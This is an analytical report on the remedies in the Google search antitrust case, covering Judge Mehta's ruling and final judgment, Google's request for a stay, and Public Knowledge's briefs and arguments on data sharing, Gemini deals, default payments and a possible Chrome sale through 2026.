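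Judge Mehta changed the definition of a qualified competitor to include AI companies that plan to compete "in or with" the search markets, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity can apply for Google's data. He excluded the data used to train Gemini because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google's search records made its AI products better than others.

The ban on exclusive deals for Gemini was less of a defeat for Google, which had proposed such a ban itself. Mehta broadened it to cover other Google AI products in browsers and on Apple devices as well. Google may still pay Samsung to install Gemini, as long as Samsung is free to install ChatGPT too. It may also build Gemini into Chrome, which Mehta declined to forbid because Meta, xAI and Microsoft all distribute AI through their own products.

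### Google's response and the final judgment

Google and the plaintiffs could not agree on how to turn the opinion into an order, so they filed competing drafts on September 17. Google (2025) told Mehta that its version followed his ruling while the plaintiffs were reviving ideas he had rejected. It correctly pointed out that he had accepted its proposed remedies "in full", with modifications, but its quotation left out the part of the same sentence in which he also adopted part of the plaintiffs' proposal.

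The parties disagreed most sharply about which AI products the judgment should cover. The plaintiffs wanted to include anything that "involves or makes use of" generative AI. Google objected that it had put generative AI into every significant product it offers, so the plaintiffs' wording would cover tools that find old pictures in Google Photos or draft emails in Gmail. It proposed several narrower definitions, each limited to a particular kind of product.

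The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) entered the final judgment on December 5. In a second opinion issued the same day, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta explained that he had taken the plaintiffs' broad definition and added a condition from Google's, that one of the product's principal functions must be answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. Gemini meets this condition, as would a later Google chatbot under another name, but Gmail does not, even though it uses the same technology. The compromise fits his reason for including AI, although a general-purpose assistant inside an email program could be hard to classify.

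Mehta also agreed with Google that qualified competitors should have to prove every year that they still meet the requirements. The plaintiffs called this red tape. Mehta replied that an audit might come too late to stop a company from misusing the data, and he expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to pass easily.

The judgment lasts six years. The plaintiffs had wanted ten, and Google had proposed three. Mehta expected the first year would be spent setting up the technical committee, deciding who qualifies for the data and working out how to anonymize it, leaving five years for the syndication licences. Most of the terms were to take effect 60 days after he entered the judgment.

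### Public Knowledge's reaction

On the day of the September ruling, Public Knowledge said it was "disappointed". In a statement attributed to Phillips, it welcomed the data sharing but called the remedies a "kneecapped version" of what the government had asked for.

Public Knowledge gave more detail that week in *Google Search Remedies*, a post subtitled "A Missed Opportunity for Tech Accountability". It praised the ban on exclusive contracts, including the rule that Google can't force Gemini onto Android phones. It considered the refusal to order structural remedies the court's biggest mistake. It also argued that Apple and Samsung hardly need Google's payments, whereas Mozilla depends on them. The distinction is sensible, but the group's May framework made no exception for Mozilla.

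The opinion only partly supports two claims in the statement. The first was that Mehta had rejected the Chrome sale, the contingent Android sale and the payment ban while "conceding in all respects" that the government had made sound arguments for each. This is nearly true of the payment ban, since he called the reasons for it "sound". On Chrome, he agreed that the default setting helps Google dominate search but found that the plaintiffs had not justified a sale. The claim is wrong about Android, because he wrote that the plaintiffs had "not explained how a future sale of Android would promote competition".

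Phillips also said that the judge had given Google "free rein to continue abusing its dominant power". But the ruling did bar Google from making the exclusive agreements at the center of the case, and required it to give its competitors data and search results. Google must also disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it can't raise prices by secretly adjusting them.

Her complaint is stronger on conduct outside those agreements. Mehta rejected general bans on retaliation and circumvention as too vague, and he refused to stop Google from favoring its own products. He also acknowledged that continued payments might weaken the other remedies. She could fairly have made the narrower charge that he left Google's most effective advantage in place.

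The longer post's account of data sharing has a similar problem. Public Knowledge criticized the single snapshot of the index and said that rivals would not get continuing access, but it did not mention that they would receive click-and-query data at least twice. It also worried that Google would engage in "malicious compliance", following the order in the least helpful way, and that the technical committee would have to go back to court. Google has limited room to do this with the index because Mehta specified the fields. The risk is greater with click-and-query data, which Google could anonymize so heavily that it met the order but left rivals with very little.

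Mehta rejected the publisher opt-out, the sharing of Gemini's training data and the ban on favoring Gemini, but he opened Google's search data to AI companies and applied the exclusivity ban to Gemini. Public Knowledge said that he had "summarily rejected the AI-related remedies", and gave the publisher opt-out as its example, although earlier in the same post it had acknowledged the two AI measures he adopted.

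Public Knowledge had a better argument about the law, which was that a court should not let a monopolist continue harmful conduct just because the monopolist shares the proceeds with other companies. Mehta cited decisions that require judges to consider harm to third parties, but he also quoted a 1961 Supreme Court ruling that economic hardship cannot block a court-ordered sale if no other remedy would work. The group's argument therefore depends on showing that the milder remedies will fail, which nobody could yet do in September 2025.

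### The case for a digital regulator

Public Knowledge concluded from the ruling that courts cannot be "the end-all, be-all of antitrust". It asked Congress to pass a law specific to digital platforms that would deal with conflicts of interest, discrimination, and companies favoring their own products. It also wanted a digital regulator that could monitor dominant platforms continuously and update the rules as technology changed.

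Public Knowledge had held this view for more than a year before the 2025 decision. Its post "Beyond Remedies" is undated, but it says Mehta issued his liability ruling "last week", which places it in mid-August 2024. The post correctly predicted that he would probably choose injunctions over a breakup.

Public Knowledge's earlier post argued more fully for a digital regulator. It compared Google with AT&T, whose breakup drew on more than a decade of work by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks. A judge in a search case has no such agency to consult. Public Knowledge said a digital regulator could advise courts on technical matters such as moving data between services, and could act without waiting years for a lawsuit. The group supported several bills, including the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would restrict how large platforms favor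 their own products. Brookings' *Google's antitrust troubles demonstrate the need for a digital regulator* (2024) also called for a new agency, arguing that neither the courts nor the Federal Trade Commission could supervise the restructuring of a company like Google.

Mehta's opinion supports part of this argument. He rejected the publisher opt-out and the ban on self-preferencing largely because they did not match the violation he had found, a limit Congress would not face. But he rejected the sale of Android and the sharing of ads data at least partly for lack of evidence. A regulator would still need such evidence, though it might be better at collecting it.

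Europe already has a law for large digital platforms, the Digital Markets Act, but Google filtered out 99 percent of the queries it was supposed to share under that law. Public Knowledge did not explain in either post how an American regulator would prevent the same thing.

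## Public Knowledge's court briefs on the stay and the appeal, 2026

On January 16, 2026, Google appealed and asked Mehta for a partial stay pending appeal, which would suspend part of the final judgment while a higher court reviewed it. According to MLex's *Google seeks partial stay of judgment in US DOJ's search monopoly lawsuit* (2026), Google wanted to suspend its duties to share search index data and click-and-query data with qualified competitors and to syndicate search results and text ads to them. Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, Mulholland, wrote in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026) that these duties put Americans' privacy at risk.

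Google promised to comply with everything else in the meantime. As PYMNTS reported, Google did not try to delay the limits on its distribution contracts, including those for preloading Gemini.

Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a party asking the court for a stay must show that it is likely to win the appeal, that it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, that a stay would not substantially harm others, and that the public interest favors one. In a brief that Bergmayer wrote and filed on February 5, Public Knowledge argued that Google failed all four parts of this Supreme Court test.

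### Whether Google was likely to win

Google argued that its default deals with browser companies were "competition on the merits" because it had the best search engine and the browser companies wanted it. Both sides relied on the 2001 Microsoft decision. In that case, Microsoft had given internet access providers incentives to promote its Internet Explorer browser over Netscape's Navigator, and the appeals court held that even a monopolist may offer its product at an attractive price. Google said its revenue-share payments were no different from such an offer.

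Public Knowledge pointed out that in the same decision the court condemned Microsoft's exclusive deals with those providers, even though Netscape could still reach people in "more costly and less effective" ways. By the same logic, a default deal can be exclusive even if users can visit another search engine. The group compared this to a contract for the only car rental counter at an airport, which is exclusive even if travelers can take a shuttle bus to a rival's lot.

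This reading of the precedent is sound. Google also cited *Rambus v. FTC* (2008) to argue that the plaintiffs had to show browser companies would have chosen differently without the deals. Public Knowledge replied that *Rambus* was about deception and did not apply to exclusive contracts. The best evidence on the point is that Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 for the option to make other search engines the default while keeping its revenue share, and Google refused. Public Knowledge did not use this evidence, but the U.S. Department of Justice later cited it on appeal.

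Public Knowledge also made a serious factual mistake when it told Mehta three times that Google's agreements covered more than 90 percent of the US search market. That figure is roughly Google's market share, while the agreements covered only about half of queries. The U.S. Department of Justice, citing the liability opinion, attributes about 30 percentage points of that coverage to browser deals and 19.4 to Android deals.

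The group didn't need the higher number because Mehta had already held that half the market was enough, and the Microsoft court said that a smaller share can be enough under Section 2.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, told the court that the index data came from more than 25 years of investment, and that spammers could use its spam scores to avoid detection. Public Knowledge replied that rivals would receive only a few facts about each page, and that the spam scores would go out of date as Google revised them. It added that courts often make monopolists disclose proprietary information. In 2025, for example, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order giving rival app stores access to the catalogue of apps in Google's Play Store.

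These are good reasons to think the harm would be limited. The group's claim that the data is not a trade secret at all is less convincing. It quoted a definition under which a trade secret must provide "an actual or potential economic advantage over others", but a search engine that is better at filtering out spam would seem to have such an advantage.

Google also argued that if it won the appeal, nobody could make the disclosed data secret again. Public Knowledge answered that this reasoning would make a stay automatic in every case about sharing information. It would not, because Google would still have to satisfy the other three parts of the test after showing irreparable harm.

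On privacy, Public Knowledge relied on the safeguards in the final judgment. Google must anonymize the user data before sharing it, and the companies that receive it must meet security standards and agree to audits. The group claimed that these safeguards protect users at least as well as Google does when it shares data with advertisers, but it offered no evidence for the comparison. The technical committee still had to recommend the details of the safeguards.

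Google also argued that the appeal should come before "the private search queries of Google users are shared without their consent", as quoted in MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order*. Public Knowledge did not answer this directly, but noted that Google already trains its own systems on those queries, which makes it harder for Google to present itself as protecting its users' privacy.

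### The argument about AI

Public Knowledge focused mainly on the harm delay would cause. It argued that AI companies were the first real challenge to Google's search engine in years, that an appeal would take years, and that Google could use that time to do in AI what it had done in search.

Public Knowledge's brief cited the December 2024 market shares from Mehta's remedies opinion, which were 85 percent for OpenAI, 7 percent for Gemini and 3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app about 140 million. Public Knowledge took these numbers as a sign that no company had yet secured its position. But by the same numbers OpenAI was far ahead of Google, and the data was 14 months old when the group filed its brief.

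The group also cited Google's agreements to distribute Gemini on Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo devices. In its post about the brief, it wrote that these deals replicated "precisely the default-agreement strategy the court found illegal". That claim is too strong, because Mehta found exclusivity illegal, and the final judgment permits non-exclusive deals for Gemini.

#### The Apple agreement

On January 12, four days before Google appealed, Google and Apple announced a multi-year agreement to base Siri and Apple's other AI features on Google's Gemini models. Citing Bloomberg, Public Knowledge said Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. It estimated that the agreement could bring Gemini to as many as 2.5 billion devices.

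Apple pays Google the $1 billion, which complicates a comparison with the search deals, in which Google paid Apple. Public Knowledge replied that Apple still receives far more from Google than it pays, so the $1 billion is in effect a discount on Google's search payments. The discount would be 5 percent of the estimated $20 billion that Google paid Apple in 2022.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the search payments helped Google win the Siri contract. The same arithmetic would apply to any company that both buys from Google and sells to it. To show a connection, the group would need evidence that Apple got a better price because of the search deal or that one agreement depended on the other, and it offered no evidence of either.

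Public Knowledge also said that no other AI company could use an existing financial relationship to get this kind of distribution. That may be true, but ChatGPT reached the iPhone before Gemini did, without such a relationship. In May, iClarified (2026) reported that Apple was preparing to open iOS 27, its next phone software, to other companies' assistants.

#### Google's crawler

In its post, Public Knowledge also used figures from Cloudflare, which sells website owners tools for managing crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Cloudflare calculated that Google's crawler accesses 3.2 times more of the web than OpenAI's and 4.8 times more than Microsoft's. Public Knowledge said this was because Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so publishers can't refuse the AI use without disappearing from search results. Publishers do face that choice with the AI in Google Search,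 but not with the models covered by Google-Extended.

The figures show a real advantage, but refusing the stay would not have reduced it, because Mehta had already rejected an opt-out for publishers. The index data would help a rival find pages it did not know about, but would not give it permission to copy them.

#### What a stay would have changed

A stay would have had very little direct effect on Gemini's distribution. Google had not asked to suspend the ban on exclusive deals or the one-year limit, so Samsung could install ChatGPT alongside Gemini whatever Mehta decided. The provisions Google wanted to suspend would not have affected the Siri agreement either.

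Delay could still have hurt AI companies that wanted Google's data and search results to improve their own products. That was a good argument against the stay, but Public Knowledge mixed it with a weaker one about distribution. It wrote in its post that Google wanted to pause "most of the remedies". In the brief, it argued that a stay would let exclusive deals continue to keep DuckDuckGo out of the main distribution channels, although Google had not asked to keep those deals.

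Google's position in AI seems to have improved since 2024. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* put Google's "AI model share" at 21 percent in August 2026. That figure may not measure the same thing as the 7 percent in Mehta's opinion, so the two don't show that Gemini's share has tripled. In *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*, the American Economic Liberties Project also cited Gemini's growth as a reason for stronger remedies. Mehta never granted a stay, so a stay cannot explain that growth.

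### Why Mehta refused the stay

Mehta denied Google's request on May 7 without prejudice. Google may ask again once a competitor is lined up to receive access, according to *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026). The Justice Department and the states had opposed the request "only for now", because data sharing and syndication were still months away. Mehta agreed with them that Google could not yet show irreparable harm. He wrote in his order that nobody had "any concrete point of reference" for the harm these provisions might cause (quoted in MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026).

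Public Knowledge had told Mehta that competitors needed the data immediately. He refused the stay, as Public Knowledge wanted, but because no competitor was about to receive the data. He did not have to decide whether the index data was a trade secret, whether the privacy safeguards were good enough, or whether delay would help Google in AI.

### The appeal

Google filed its opening brief in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in May. The Justice Department and the states, which had won the case, responded in late July and cross-appealed to seek their own changes to the judgment. Public Knowledge filed its second amicus brief on August 4.

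| Issue | Google | Justice Department and states | Public Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly rulings | Reverse | Uphold | Uphold |
| Data sharing and syndication | Strike down | Uphold | Uphold |
| Default payments | Keep them legal | Ban | Ban |
| Sale of Chrome | Opposed | Not appealed | Order a sale |

#### Default payments

Public Knowledge asked the appeals court to vacate the judgment insofar as it lets Google make "search-related payments to distributors", according to MLex's *Google's search defaults cut off path rivals needed to grow* (2026). The American Antitrust Institute, another advocacy group, asked for a ban on default payments the same day, according to its announcement, *AAI urges DC Circuit to affirm Google's liability but strengthen remedy* (2026).

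The U.S. Department of Justice provided the fullest legal argument for a ban. It relied on *United States v. du Pont* (1961), in which a trial judge had refused to make du Pont sell illegally acquired stock because the sale would hurt innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that a court must first make sure the remedy restores competition, and can consider hardship only when choosing between remedies that would work.

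The department argued that Mehta rejected the ban because it might hurt distributors, without first deciding whether the remedy could succeed without it. He had also found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, but the judgment does not address that. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

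This is a strong argument, especially since Mehta admitted that continued payments could "blunt the effectiveness" of his other remedies. His best defense is that he promised to reconsider a ban if those remedies fail. The government replied that the law requires an effective remedy now. It also noted that Google wants any later change to depend on "changed circumstances", which could make a ban harder to obtain.

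A ban need not cover every distributor. The U.S. Department of Justice accepted that if a partial ban and a complete one would both be effective, a court could consider which would harm third parties less. That might allow an exemption for Mozilla, which depends on Google's payments and filed its own brief on appeal.

#### Chrome

Public Knowledge asked the appeals court to order a sale of Chrome, which the government did not request. The U.S. Department of Justice stated in its October brief that the plaintiffs "do not cross-appeal the divestiture ruling", so Economic Liberties was wrong to describe the government's cross-appeal as seeking a sale. Public Knowledge's request has little chance of success because appeals courts rarely grant an outside group something that none of the parties has requested.

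Drecksler (2026) reports in *Public Knowledge asks the appeals court to force a Chrome divestiture* that the group's argument was partly about privacy. Google decides how much tracking Chrome allows and also runs an advertising business that benefits from tracking. In 2025, it abandoned a plan to block third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. Public Knowledge argued that a separate owner would set its own privacy rules and decide how to build search and AI into the browser.

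Google has a conflict of interest over cookies, but the court found monopolies in search and search text ads, and cookies have little to do with either. The argument also does not address Mehta's main reason for refusing a sale, that there was no clear evidence the illegal contracts explained Google's dominance.

A new owner could also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Perplexity, two of the interested buyers, would have an obvious reason to promote their AI products in the browser.

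#### Google's answer

Google replied in October with the argument it had made in January. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it wrote, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

Google also argued in its opening brief that a remedy should restore only the ground rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts. Public Knowledge had already argued in its stay brief that plaintiffs need not match every piece of index data to a specific search that a rival lost. The U.S. Department of Justice made a similar point on appeal, noting that Google's own expert had testified that nobody could reconstruct what would have happened without the contracts. The government's position is more practical, because a strict version of Google's test would be hardest to meet for the longest-lasting monopolies.

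Google's objection to helping AI companies is harder to dismiss. Google argued that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not exist in the period the court examined and were growing quickly without help, iClarified reported. The government answered that Google had proposed applying the ban on exclusive deals to AI products. But a company can accept limits on its contracts without agreeing that it should supply its competitors with data.

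The two sides also disagree about what the Microsoft case allows. Google says the court in that case helped makers of software that could strengthen rival operating systems, whereas chatbots do not help rival search engines. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that some chatbots can lead people to a search engine, and that chatbots threaten Google's dominance directly. The second point is stronger because it matches the reasoning Mehta took from the Microsoft case.

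### The position in December 2026

The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear argument as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled argument by October 21, and it is not known to have set a date since. Economic Liberties expected a hearing in early 2027.

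A year after Mehta entered the final judgment, no competitor is known to have received Google's data or syndicated results under it. In late October, Google complained to the district court that the Justice Department and the states were demanding measures beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. If a competitor is ready to receive the data before the appeal ends, Google can renew its request for a stay, and Mehta may then have to rule on the trade-secret and privacy arguments he left undecided in May.
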